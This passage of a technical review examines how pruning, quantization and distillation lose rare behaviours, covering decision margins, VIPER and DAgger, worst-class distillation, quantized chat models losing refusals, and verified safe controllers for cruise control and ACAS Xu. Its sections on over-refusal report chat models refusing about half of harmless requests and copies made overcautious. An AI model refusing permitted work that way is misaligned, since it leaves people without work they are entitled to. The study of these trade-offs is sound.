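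Feldman's theory is not about compression, but it bears on pruning if, as Hooker and colleagues suggest, an uncompressed network uses most of its capacity for unusual examples. If general patterns need few weights and exceptions need many, pruning will remove exceptions first and reduce average accuracy only slightly. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* reports that experiments on both images and text support Feldman's theory, but adds that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

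The theory also predicts that some exemplars will be mislabelled. *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) describes mislabelled examples and correctly labelled rare ones as statistically indistinguishable during training. Both are single examples that contradict the general pattern, so a network that stores exceptions will store both, and we should expect pruning to remove both. The wrong labels among the exemplars therefore reduce the estimated harm, but they are consistent with the theory.

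### Small decision margins

The explanation with the best recent evidence concerns the decision margin, the score of a model's top option minus the score of the runner-up. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) states that quantization reverses the top two options if it raises the runner-up's score, relative to the top option's, by more than the margin. It also states that the top option stays on top if every score changes by less than half the margin. The scores of ACAS Xu's best two advisories often differed very little, so tiny errors could change its advice.

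*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) turns this into a probability. If quantization adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ to a margin m, then

probability of a flip = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of half a standard deviation flips 31% of the time, and a margin of three standard deviations about once in 740 times. The paper tested the formula on reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that training can favour the better ones. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of flips had margins below two standard deviations. The formula slightly overstated the danger, since it predicted more flips than occurred in every combination.

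Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied margins in sixteen language models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), they propose that quantization shrinks margins roughly in a straight line:

margin after ≈ c · margin before + b

with c usually below 1, and they report that this fit predicts how many decisions flip. Shrinking alone cannot flip a decision, though. If c is 0.8 and b is 0, a margin of 0.1 becomes 0.08 and the same option still wins. A flip needs a negative b or some scatter around the line. With c = 0.8 and b = −0.2, every decision with a margin below 0.25 flips.

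*Sirius-Tiamat* tested the proposal on Laya, a text model that picks one of several listed options. Rounding lowered the margins by an average of 0.02 at 8 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits, with more scatter at fewer bits. It hardly scaled them, since c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01. Deleting Laya's top eight layers shrank the margins to about a ninth of their size but changed only 2.4% of decisions, because the scatter was small too. *HiFA4* (2026) also found narrower margins after a 4-bit method, even on questions that the original and both 4-bit versions answered correctly. The layer-deletion result is a reason not to treat narrower margins alone as damage.

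Margins matter for rare cases because a model is often unsure about inputs unlike its training data. Laya's margin was below 1 on 4% of test questions similar to its training data and on 59% of public benchmark questions in an unfamiliar format. Deleting six layers changed 0.9% of decisions on the familiar questions and 9.1% on the unfamiliar ones. Many of the changes on unfamiliar questions did not reduce accuracy, because Laya was already close to guessing, but a test on familiar inputs can still badly underestimate how many decisions change.

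### Studies since 2025

In the closest replication, *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) looked for pruning-identified exemplars in text. They trained 9,840 networks across two architectures, four collections of text, eight pruning methods and five levels of pruning, with 30 random starts for each setting. They found exemplars in every collection. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best pruning method for BERT, a 2018 language model, changed the majority answer on 3% of test items at 20% pruning, 5% at 50% and 13% at 90%.

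Some of the most extreme figures are weak evidence about rare cases. At 99% pruning, several methods produced exemplars on 50% of the items in a two-class task and 66% in the three-class task. A network that gave the same answer to every item would produce about the same percentages.

Accuracy fell much further on the exemplars than on the full test set, as in the ImageNet study. The exemplars were longer texts with harder words, and they included many of the training examples that most influenced what the network learned. They came from both common and uncommon classes, in roughly the same proportions as the data except for the most frequent classes. Tropeano and colleagues' results therefore support the idea that pruning hurts a particular minority of inputs, but give little support to the idea that rare classes suffer first.

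Recent work on quantization finds the same concentration among uncertain decisions:

- Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized language models for social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score, and uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.
- *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examined a decision model called Clef-flash. It gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions, and those questions contained between 86% and 100% of the flips, depending on the build.
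- *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) found that 6-bit weights changed 3.4% of an image classifier's decisions overall, but 16.9% of decisions among the fifth of images with the smallest margins. That fifth accounts for nearly all the flips.
- *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared three models with their 8-bit copies on 307,900 decisions each. Accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points and overall agreement was about 99%. On questions that ask for a score, where neighbouring levels often have similar probabilities, agreement was around 97%.

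Which inputs are vulnerable also seems to depend more on the original model than on the compression method. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The paired methods' errors on individual texts had an average correlation of 0.82. A developer who loses an important case with one method may well lose it with another of similar precision.

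*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found something similar in language models that use software tools. Quantization mostly made the models' existing mistakes more frequent, and only 0.18% of failures were of a new kind. One model already tended to call tools that did not exist, and its quantized copy did so more often. If this holds elsewhere, an original model's occasional errors are a useful guide to what a smaller copy will get wrong.

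There is less direct evidence about rarity. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantized small language models still write rare words that they can no longer define. A test that only checks fluency would miss this. The finding is about vocabulary, and the other quantization studies sort inputs by the model's uncertainty rather than by how often the inputs occur.

### Rare behaviour with a wide margin

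An unusual photograph of a crab is a poor proxy for a safety behaviour, because a behaviour that is rare in use may be common in training. A developer may have deliberately trained an alarm or a refusal with thousands of examples, so that the model gives it with great confidence when it is needed. None of the three explanations implies that compression would remove such a behaviour first.

*QuantiBias* (2026) makes this argument for chat models. Each bit removed from the weights roughly doubles the noise in the margins, but a behaviour will almost never flip if all its margins are many times larger than the noise. The paper places refusals of openly harmful requests in this group. In its tests, these refusals stayed intact at lower precision, while bias in open-ended answers grew worse. The paper describes this explanation as consistent with its measurements, but not proven by them.

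A collision-avoidance policy can have both wide and narrow margins. When two aircraft are seconds from impact, the score for turning is probably far above the score for doing nothing. Earlier in the encounter, the two scores are equal at the point where the advice changes, and compression can easily move that point. If the advice changes a moment later, the aircraft may still turn in time, but in an encounter that never gets far past that point, the alert may not come at all. The risk to a safety behaviour therefore depends on how wide its margins are in the states where it has to start, and how often it occurs in the data is at best a rough guide to that.

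Even wide margins do not protect every decision. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, a 4-bit build of Clef-flash flipped 11 of the 18,125 decisions that the original made with at least 90% confidence, and a 4-bit build of a larger model flipped 28 of 19,233. No 8-bit build of either model flipped any. However, *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), which compared tools that convert image classifiers to 8 bits for use on phones, found that conversions that damaged accuracy also flipped many confident decisions. Margins predicted the flips only when the conversion kept the model's accuracy.

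## The view that training can be aimed at the rare cases

Compression loses rare behaviour partly because the accompanying training counts every example equally, and a developer can change this. Julian and colleagues did so with the asymmetric loss for ACAS Xu. Supporters of this view would do something similar for any simplified model. They would find the inputs on which a mistake would be serious, make sure the training data include them, and give them more weight in the loss.

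For a policy, even getting those inputs into the data is hard, because the states in the data depend on which policy is acting.

### Learning from the smaller policy's own runs

A straightforward way to distil a policy is to run the original, record what it does in each state, and train the student on the recording. When the student then acts alone, its errors build up. If a student driving a car picks a wrong action in one state out of 1,000, it will make at least one mistake in about 63% of 1,000-step drives. The mistake leaves the car slightly out of position, in a state that the recording may not cover, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too.

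A recording of good driving contains very little steering back into the lane, because a good driver seldom drifts out of it. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) makes the point more generally for original policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. Such a policy visits only a small fraction of the possible states, even if it learned to handle many others in training. A student that sees only the visited states has no chance to copy the original's behaviour in the others.

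In DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the original policy labels the states that the latest student reached, and the next student trains on all the data so far. VIPER, the method for extracting decision trees, borrows this loop. If a student drifts out of the lane while driving, the next training set includes how the original would steer back.

Neural networks can use the same idea without storing a growing dataset. In student-driven distillation, the student acts, and each update moves its action probabilities closer to the original's in the states it has just visited:

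update direction = −E[ Σₜ ∇ CE(original's probabilities in sₜ, student's probabilities in sₜ) ]

The states sₜ come from the student's own runs, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the student's weights. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this in 1,000 random grid worlds, where an agent moves among walls and rewards on a 20-by-20 board. They compared it with training on the original's runs and on runs with random actions. The student trained on its own runs matched the original well in the states it reached, which are the states that matter once it is in use.

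However, the method is mathematically flawed because the update doesn't account for how changing the student changes which states it will visit. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the update is therefore generally not the gradient of any loss. If the student stores separate probabilities for each state and gives every action some chance, the updates still converge to the original's behaviour. If the developer also trains the student on rewards from the environment, the updates can cycle forever. In the counterexample, the original can distinguish two states but the student cannot, and a much smaller network could easily have the same limitation.

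The remedy is to penalise the student at each step by the size of its mismatch with the original in the next state. This teaches the student to avoid states where it copies the original badly. It should help with emergencies the student can avoid, but not much with those other drivers cause.

### VIPER's weight

DAgger brings costly states into the data but treats a missed evasive turn like any other disagreement. VIPER adds a weight that comes from the original's own estimates of future reward. V(s) is the total reward the original expects from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first and then carries on as usual. The cost of the student's choice in one state is then

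cost(s) = V(s) − Q(s, student's action)

Bastani and colleagues show that these costs, added up over the student's run, equal on average the reward by which it falls short of the original. This makes them a natural thing to minimise, but the function is awkward to optimise directly. VIPER therefore uses an upper limit, the cost of the worst action available:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

VIPER works in rounds, as DAgger does, but before fitting each tree it draws a new training set from the pool of collected state-action pairs, choosing each pair with probability proportional to its weight. It then fits the tree with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree one yes-or-no test at a time.

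Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100 in every state of a pool of 10,000. In 9,999 of them, the worst action still leads to a reward of 99.5, so the weight is 0.5. In the last one, the worst action leads to a crash and a reward of 20, so the weight is 80. Resampling raises the critical state's share of the training set from 0.01% to about 1.6%, so getting that state wrong adds about 1.6 percentage points to the tree's training error instead of 0.01.

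The weight also improves the theoretical guarantee. Let T be the number of steps in a run and ε the training error. DAgger's guarantee limits the student's shortfall to roughly u · T · ε, where u is the most reward a single mistake can lose. When a pole falls off its cart, all later reward is lost, so u can be as large as T and the limit grows with T². For Q-DAgger, the general algorithm behind VIPER, the limit is roughly T · ε, where each error in ε is multiplied by its state's weight. This limit stays low if the student is accurate in critical states, even if it is less accurate elsewhere. The proof assumes a loss that decision trees don't have, so the guarantee motivates VIPER but doesn't cover it.

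### When the policy with fewer errors is worse

Bastani and colleagues give a small example of how counting a student policy's errors can mislead. An agent starts in the middle of a row of 19 positions, numbered −9 to 9, and has T = 30 steps. If it walks left to position −8 and then steps down, it earns 30. If it walks to the right-hand end, it earns slightly less, say 29.5. The original policy goes left and steps down. Two simple students each walk in a single direction, one left and the other right, and both finish after 10 steps.

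| Student | Wrong actions | Reward | Total cost, V − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 of 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Always right | 9 of 10 | 29.5 | 0.5 |

Anyone choosing by fidelity would pick the student that always goes left, which matches the original until position −8, where it misses the step down and walks off the end. The other student differs from the original at nine positions but loses almost nothing.

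The last column uses the reward lost by the action the student takes, but VIPER's weight uses the reward lost by the worst action available. In this example, stepping down anywhere except position −8 ends the run with no reward, so the weight is 30 at every position where either student errs. The weighted errors total 30 for the left-going student and 270 for the right-going one, so VIPER's weight would also wrongly pick the left-going student.

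The weight could also mark the whole of a straight, empty road as critical, because a car there can always swerve into the barrier. No sensible student would do this. The weight works best when the student might choose the worst action.

It has worked well on small problems. VIPER's perfect-scoring tree for the video game Pong had 769 nodes, while DAgger without the weight needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459. Bastani and colleagues think this is likely because VIPER uses its nodes for critical states. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, VIPER's tree needed 9,757 nodes and still scored about 4% lower than the network.

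### The Pong tree that played perfectly and could still lose

In Bastani and colleagues' toy version of Pong, the player has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. VIPER produced a tree with only 31 nodes that survived all 250 steps of the game, as the original policy did. Because the toy game's rules are simple equations, the researchers could then try to prove that the tree never loses, by showing that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. They wrote the game and the tree as constraints and had a solver search for a starting position from which the ball would not return in time.

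The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not fail from that position, so distillation had lost a rare behaviour. This happened even though VIPER had weighted the states by how much a wrong action could reduce future reward, and the tree had a perfect score.

The failure was easy to repair once the researchers could see it. They found a region of states where the tree took a clearly bad action, and added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. A slightly longer paddle also solved the problem. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

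The episode illustrates the main limit of weighting. Resampling can make a high-stakes state more common in the training set, but only if some run reached that state. Even then, the weight is only as accurate as the original policy's estimate of Q. If the original policy has never encountered two failed sensors, its estimate of how bad a wrong action would be there may be far off, and VIPER would use that estimate. If the original policy has no Q, VIPER uses the logarithm of its action probabilities instead. The weight then measures how unlikely the original policy is to take an action, which may not match the harm the action would do.

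### Measuring how much a small mistake matters

Recent work in robotics has looked for a better weight. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, call a state critical if a small error there could ruin the task:

criticality(s) = max over small δ of F(s, a + δ) − F(s, a)

Here a is the demonstrator's action, δ is a small change to it, and F is a score that rises with the risk of failure. To estimate F, they freeze a policy trained by ordinary imitation and train an adversary to make it fail by nudging its actions within a fixed limit. This avoids the barrier problem because the measure covers only actions close to the demonstrator's.

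They then trained new policies on data in which critical states appeared more often, and compared this with other ways of weighting. The table gives successes per 100 attempts on four simulated tasks.

| States weighted by | Stack cubes | Turn faucet | Insert peg | Hammer nail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all equal) | 68 | 39 | 26 | 61 | 48.5 |
| Distance to the object | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
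| Best Q minus average Q | 74 | 33 | 10 | 67 | 46.0 |
| Variance of Q | 77 | 44.6 | 10 | 65 | 49.2 |
| Harm from small errors | 91 | 47 | 25 | 83 | 61.5 |

Weighting states by the gap between the best and average Q, which is similar to VIPER's weight, did slightly worse than no weighting. Weighting them by distance nearly destroyed the policy, even though delicate work happens near objects. Guessing which states are critical can evidently do far more harm than treating them all alike.

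Even the best weight did not improve results on the peg task. Ciftci and colleagues explain that the unweighted policy was already accurate in that task's critical states, so its failures had other causes. They add that weighting cannot teach a strategy or a recovery that is missing from the demonstrations. The gain on the faucet is small enough to be due to chance, but the gains on the cubes and the nail are too large for that.

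On a real robot, the same weighting raised success from 14 to 19 out of 25 for stacking cubes, and from 14 to 22 out of 25 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. The adversary needed 50 practice runs on the robot for the first task and 150 for the second, many of them intended to fail. Such runs are acceptable with cubes, but for an aircraft or a car they would need a good simulator. The policies learned from demonstrations and were not made smaller, so the results show that weighting helps imitation, but not how much of the benefit would remain in a smaller network.

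### A robot that copied the right actions and still failed

In *Beyond Policy Patches*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of states and the choice of weights on real robots. Their main policy was a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It handled the easy parts of a task but failed at moments that needed millimetre precision, so they trained small specialist networks for those moments. With a specialist network taking over, two robot arms put a peg into a socket in all 30 attempts.

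The aim was to move the specialist's skill into the main policy and then discard the specialist. The main policy is larger than the specialist, so any loss of skill is unlikely to come from a lack of capacity. Yet after training directly on 10 recorded runs, the main policy succeeded in only 18 of 30 attempts. It had copied the specialist's jerky movements along with the useful ones, and it drifted into states that the recordings did not cover.

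Jiang and colleagues then changed the training targets while keeping the recorded states. Training on one new action from the specialist in each state gave 20 successes, and training on eight gave 23. Weighting those eight by the specialist's estimate of their value gave 27. The weights came from applying the softmax formula used in distillation to each action's estimated value relative to the other seven. The temperature was 0.1, which strongly favours the best few actions. Finally, they had the main policy act alone for 10 runs while the specialist supplied labels, as in DAgger, and success rose to 30 out of 30.

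In a table-clearing task, training on 10 recorded runs by the teacher gave 22 successes out of 30, and 50 recorded runs gave 27. Combining 10 recorded runs with 10 of the student's own gave 30. The difference between 27 and 30 could be chance, but results on a second task differ in the same direction. A run in which the student makes its own mistakes seems to be worth several error-free runs by the teacher.

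This method also depends on a list of the critical parts of each task, which the experimenters marked by hand. Any part they overlooked would have received no specialist and no correction. When Jiang and colleagues froze the value estimates during the student's own runs, performance slowly declined. It improved only if they kept updating the estimates on the states the student reached. VIPER uses fixed estimates from the original, so it may face the same problem when a student strays far from the original's usual states.

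### Distilling a classifier for its worst class

A classifier does not choose its next input, so drift is not an issue and only the weighting remains. Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, replace the usual average loss with the loss of whichever class is doing worst:

loss = max over classes y of [ Σᵢ pᵧ(xᵢ) · ℓ(y, student on xᵢ) / Σᵢ pᵧ(xᵢ) ]

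Here pᵧ(xᵢ) is the probability the teacher assigns to class y for image xᵢ, and ℓ is the student's loss if y is the label. The fraction is the average loss for class y, with each image weighted by pᵧ(xᵢ). Dividing by the sum of these weights makes a class with 50 images count as much as one with 5,000.

A maximum is hard to minimise on small batches of data, so training alternates between two moves. It first raises the weight λ of each class that is doing badly,

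new λᵧ ∝ λᵧ · exp(γ · loss of class y)

where γ sets how fast the weights change, and then trains the student for a few steps with the new weights. If two classes both start at 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and γ is 1, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73.

A large network can fit every training example, however, and weighting the classes then has almost no effect because the training loss is already close to zero. Wang and colleagues therefore measure each class's loss on separate validation images and turn the weights into required margins. The student must score the correct class above the others by a wider margin when that class has a high weight. Widening these margins seems sensible because compression tends to flip decisions with small ones.

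The baselines were ordinary training, ordinary distillation, a version that only shifts the teacher's scores after training, and two earlier methods that adapt the distillation loss. The table below compares ordinary distillation with the combination of teacher and student losses that did best on the worst class. The long-tailed datasets have many images of some classes and few of others, and each class counts equally in their averages.

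| Dataset | Ordinary distillation: worst class | Average | Best combination: worst class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7% | 94.3% | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.8% | 74.6% | 45.3% | 73.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 4.2% | 59.7% | 17.8% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 36.7% | 69.5% | 75.6% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 0.0% | 43.9% | 13.2% | 31.9% |

On long-tailed CIFAR-10, ordinary distillation reduced worst-class accuracy from 57.3% in the teacher to 36.7% in a student of the same size. The new loss functions more than doubled the student's worst-class accuracy and also raised its average accuracy. On TinyImageNet and long-tailed CIFAR-100, however, they lowered average accuracy by about 12 points, and the student still misclassified more than 80% of examples from the worst class. Lower average accuracy might be acceptable if the worst class is a warning, but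 hardly if it is a breed of dog.

The improvement over simpler remedies is smaller than the table suggests. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, shifting the ordinary teacher's scores gave 74.3% on the worst class, and training a teacher for its worst class, without distillation, gave 74.8%. A developer who needs a smaller model can't just adjust the large one, but these figures suggest that much of the problem was a bias against rare labels, like the one that made the MNIST student answer "3" too rarely.

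How the teacher was trained also matters. On CIFAR-100, training both the teacher and the student for their worst class lowered the student's worst-class accuracy to 27.6%, far below ordinary distillation. According to the paper's theory, the student benefits from a teacher with accurate probabilities within each class, even if that teacher does poorly on its own worst class.

The students in the table are the same size as their teachers. Wang and colleagues also distilled a 56-layer network into a 32-layer one on the long-tailed datasets, and some of these students had a better balance of average and worst-class accuracy than the larger teachers.

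This loss protects classes, and a safety-relevant case may be only a small part of one. If the label is "pedestrian", the loss is high when the student does badly on pedestrians as a whole, but a student that fails only on people in wheelchairs at night can still have a low loss for the class. To protect them, someone would have to identify this group beforehand and label enough examples of it.

### What a language model sees while it shrinks

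Many ways of quantizing language models use a small set of texts, either to choose the rounding or to retrain the model slightly to compensate for it. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of texts matters. They quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat, which originally complied with 0.3% of harmful requests, using three methods that include some retraining, each with only 10 examples. The table shows how often the 4-bit copies complied.

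| Method | Ordinary chats | Prompts that train obedience indirectly | Harmful requests with harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Scores on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, stayed between 6.40 and 6.71, against 6.65 for the original, so a check of quality alone would have missed all of this. (The paper's text and table disagree on a few values; for LLM-QAT with harmful answers, the text gives 83.7%.)

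Rounding is probably not the main cause. The 8-bit copies, which round far more finely, complied with between 15.1% and 41.7% of harmful requests after training on ordinary chats, almost as many as the 4-bit copies. A little retraining on chats without refusals seems to have been enough to make the copies refuse less often. Adding refusals to the examples is the natural response, but this comparison does not test it, since its safest set consisted of ordinary chats.

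Chen and colleagues instead repair the model after quantization. Their method, Q-resafe, uses the original model to build a set of safety examples. It then trains only the weights in the quantized copy that matter most for safety, using direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. They report that this restores the copy's safety to about the original's level with little loss of usefulness. The safety examples are again a list, so the repair can be expected to work only for the kinds of request on it and similar ones.

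### A loss that pushes away from the untrained model

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, object that patching a finished copy needs extra data and gives up some of the efficiency that quantization is meant to provide. They change the goal of quantization itself, without using any safety examples. Their idea is to compare the chat model with its base model, the version from before it learned to follow instructions and refuse. Wherever the two differ, training must have put the difference there, and the copy should keep it:

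loss = KL(chat model ‖ copy) − α · KL(base model ‖ copy)

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p / q) measures how far the probabilities q are from p, and is zero if they are the same. The first term pulls the copy towards the chat model, using the 500 next tokens to which the chat model gives the highest probability. The second pushes it away from the base model, using the 500 tokens on which the two models differ most. The method adjusts a set of matrices that transform the weights before rounding, rather than the weights themselves.

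Wee and colleagues compressed models severely, storing both weights and intermediate results in 4 bits, and scored the models on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety.

| Model | Original | Best earlier method | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

For Llama 3.1, the new loss recovered about half of the drop caused by quantization. Part of this gain may be due to a lucky choice of settings. When Wee and colleagues raised α from 0.1 to 1, the scores were 58.6, 58.7, 58.1, 60.1 and 59.0, with no clear trend, and they reported the highest. With an ordinary KL loss alone in the same framework, the score was 58.0. The quantized copies also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and Llama 2 lost about a point on general question answering.

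One attraction of this approach is that nobody has to list the dangerous cases. But the texts that guide it are 128 Wikipedia passages, which contain no requests that a model should refuse. On such text, the chat and base models probably differ in style and format at least as much as in caution, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour the loss preserves is relevant to safety.

The loss can also make the copy overcautious. Suppose that, on a borderline request, the chat model complies 10% of the time and the base model 60%. With α = 0.75 and only these two outcomes, the loss is −0.03 for a copy that complies 30% of the time, −0.56 for one that complies 10% of the time, and −1.43 for one that complies 1% of the time. Minimising it would therefore push the copy to comply less often than the chat model. Wee and colleagues argue in an appendix that, for α = 1, the loss is lowest when the copy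 matches the chat model exactly, but the example contradicts this as well. The loss has no lower limit here, which may be why a version without their token selection broke down completely at α = 1. Their main results do not count refusals of harmless requests, so they would not reveal an overcautious copy.

### Copying refusals without copying over-refusal

A simplified model can also inherit over-refusal from the original model. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a Qwen chat model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning, retraining on data that included safety examples restored both behaviours, while retraining without those examples produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. High fidelity to the original was therefore a mixed result, since it restored the refusals users need as well as those that make the model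 annoying to use.

A student model can learn to refuse dangerous requests without also learning to refuse harmless ones. *SafeSteer* (2026) used student-driven distillation to pass on the caution of a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, and the students did not pick up its over-refusal. Each student trains on replies it writes itself, which may make it easier to correct the unsafe ones without disturbing the rest. *SafeSteer* did not study compression, though, and a much smaller student might be worse at distinguishing a dangerous question about household chemicals from an innocent one.

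## The view that a simplified policy should be proved safe

Training aimed at rare cases can still miss some of them, as it did with VIPER's tree for toy Pong. On this view, developers should prove that the simplified policy is safe in every state within a stated range, including states that no run has reached, rather than rely on finding dangerous states one at a time.

A safety proof must hold in rare states as well as common ones. A proof that a car never gets too close to the one in front fails if the car does so in even one reachable state, whether that state comes up every day or once in a million journeys. To get such a proof, the developer has to supply a mathematical model of how the world responds to each action and an exact statement of what must never happen. The policy must also be simple enough for a computer to check.

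### Keeping only the actions that are safe in every state

*SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) builds the safety guarantee into the simplification. Its main example is a cruise control that must keep a minimum distance from the car in front, whatever that car does. It should also follow as closely as this requirement allows.

The method begins with a permissive strategy, which lists every safe action in each state instead of choosing one. An action is listed only if the car can still stay safe afterwards, so the car never gets too close, whichever listed action it takes in each state.

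*SOS* then fits a decision tree to the list. Each leaf usually covers many states, and it allows only the actions that are safe in all of them. An ordinary tree would give the leaf whichever action suits most of its states.

An invented example with four states shows why this matters:

| Distance to the car in front | Safe actions | Best safe action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | brake | brake |
| 20 m | brake, coast | coast |
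| 30 m | brake, coast | coast |
| 40 m | brake, coast, accelerate | accelerate |

A tree with one leaf per state can reproduce the list of safe actions exactly. To prune it, the method merges neighbouring leaves and keeps the actions they share. It does not merge leaves that have no action in common. Merging the leaves for 10 m and 20 m keeps only braking, and merging those for 30 m and 40 m keeps braking and coasting. Another round would leave a single leaf that always brakes. Merging can remove actions from a state but never add one, so the pruned tree takes only actions already on the safe list.

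If the developer instead picks the best action for each state before pruning, the leaves for 10 m and 20 m share no action, so merging them means choosing between braking and coasting. The tree no longer records that braking is safe in both states while coasting is safe only at 20 m. If the developer merges all four leaves and takes the most common action, the car will coast at 10 m and may crash. Coasting is safe in the other three states, so averaging over all four hides the rare danger. Safe pruning rules out coasting for any merged leaf that includes the 10 m state, however rarely that state occurs.

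Ashok and colleagues therefore prune the permissive tree first. They then use reinforcement learning to find the best strategy among the remaining actions, and fit a second tree that reproduces this strategy exactly. The table shows some of the resulting cruise controllers. The last column gives the distance to the car in front, summed over a run, so lower is better.

| Controller | Size | Total distance |
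|---|---|---|
| Original list | 5,931,154 entries | 2,627 |
| Exact tree | 2,713 nodes | 2,627 |
| One round of pruning | 1,725 nodes | 3,618 |
| Two rounds, and no splitting of groups under 10 states | 1,249 nodes | 4,210 |
| Two rounds, and no splitting of groups under 20 states | 1,131 nodes | 14,039 |

(The paper's introduction gives the size of the fourth controller as 1,247 nodes.) The first reduction looks larger than it is, because only 304,752 of the original entries involve a real decision. The exact tree has about one node for every hundred of those entries.

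All of these controllers are safe, but heavy pruning makes the car stay farther back. Removing the last 118 nodes more than triples the total distance. Safe pruning keeps the cautious actions that ordinary compression can lose because they are rarely needed, but it removes useful ones. This loss is similar to over-refusal in a chat model.

The tree only has to fit states with whole-number values. A separate calculation covers the values in between and the time between decisions.

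### Goals that must be reached

Safe pruning preserves a guarantee that something bad will never happen, but it can break a guarantee that something good will eventually happen. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021), which describes a later tool for turning strategies into trees, gives the example of a state with two permitted actions, one of which leads back to the same state.

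For example, a robot that has to reach its charger may either wait or move closer. Waiting is harmless at any given moment, so the original strategy lists both actions. If pruning keeps only "wait", the robot never moves. *dtControl 2.0* suggests preventing this by listing only actions that make progress towards the goal when computing the original strategy.

The cruise control has a milder version of the problem. The tool can compress it to a three-node tree, which slows the car to its minimum speed and keeps it there. The car will never hit the one in front, but it won't follow closely either.

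This caveat applies to rare safety behaviours that require the system to act, such as sounding an alarm, but not to those that only require it to stay out of certain states, such as avoiding another aircraft. A pruned tree could delay the alarm indefinitely. The developer can prevent this by adding a timer to the state and declaring it unsafe for ten seconds to pass after a gas leak without an alarm. Safe pruning will then preserve the alarm, but the extra variable makes the calculation larger.

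### Searching backwards from a collision

*SOS* starts from a strategy that is already known to be safe. The ACAS Xu networks, which imitate a table of scores, had no such guarantee, so researchers had to check them afterwards. Early proofs covered single outputs, showing for example that a network issues a turn advisory when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran point out that networks could pass every such check and still cause a collision, because the outcome depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves in response.

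They count a state as a collision if the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have no vertical separation. Their method works backwards from there:

1. Divide all the collision states into small regions. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 regions.
2. For each region, calculate which states could have led into it one second earlier under a given advisory.
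3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those states, and discard any state in which they would have issued a different advisory.
4. Repeat the process from the remaining states, going back another second each time.

If no states remain, the aircraft cannot reach that region. If the path leads back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, the method has found a possible collision. Bak and Tran then replay the path on the networks without rounding. If the replay produces no collision, they make the rounding finer and search again.

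Rounding reduces infinitely many states to a finite number, so a computer can simply run the networks on each one. The method therefore works for a network of any size or design, as long as the state has few variables.

Bak and Tran made the task easy for the networks by assuming that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. Even so, the search usually found a real collision in less than a minute.

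In one case, the protected aircraft was flying at 114 feet per second, and an intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The protected aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path and would have avoided a collision without the system. When the two were about 54,500 feet apart, the networks began commanding right turns and continued until the protected aircraft was back in the intruder's path. The two came within 254 feet of each other.

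The search did prove that, under these assumptions, the networks with rounded inputs never allow a collision if the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It applies to the original networks only if the developer also rounds their inputs in flight. Bak and Tran suggest that this rounding might make certification easier, with a small loss in performance. Just below that speed range, at 964 feet per second, they found a collision even without rounding, though the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart, barely inside the 500-foot limit.

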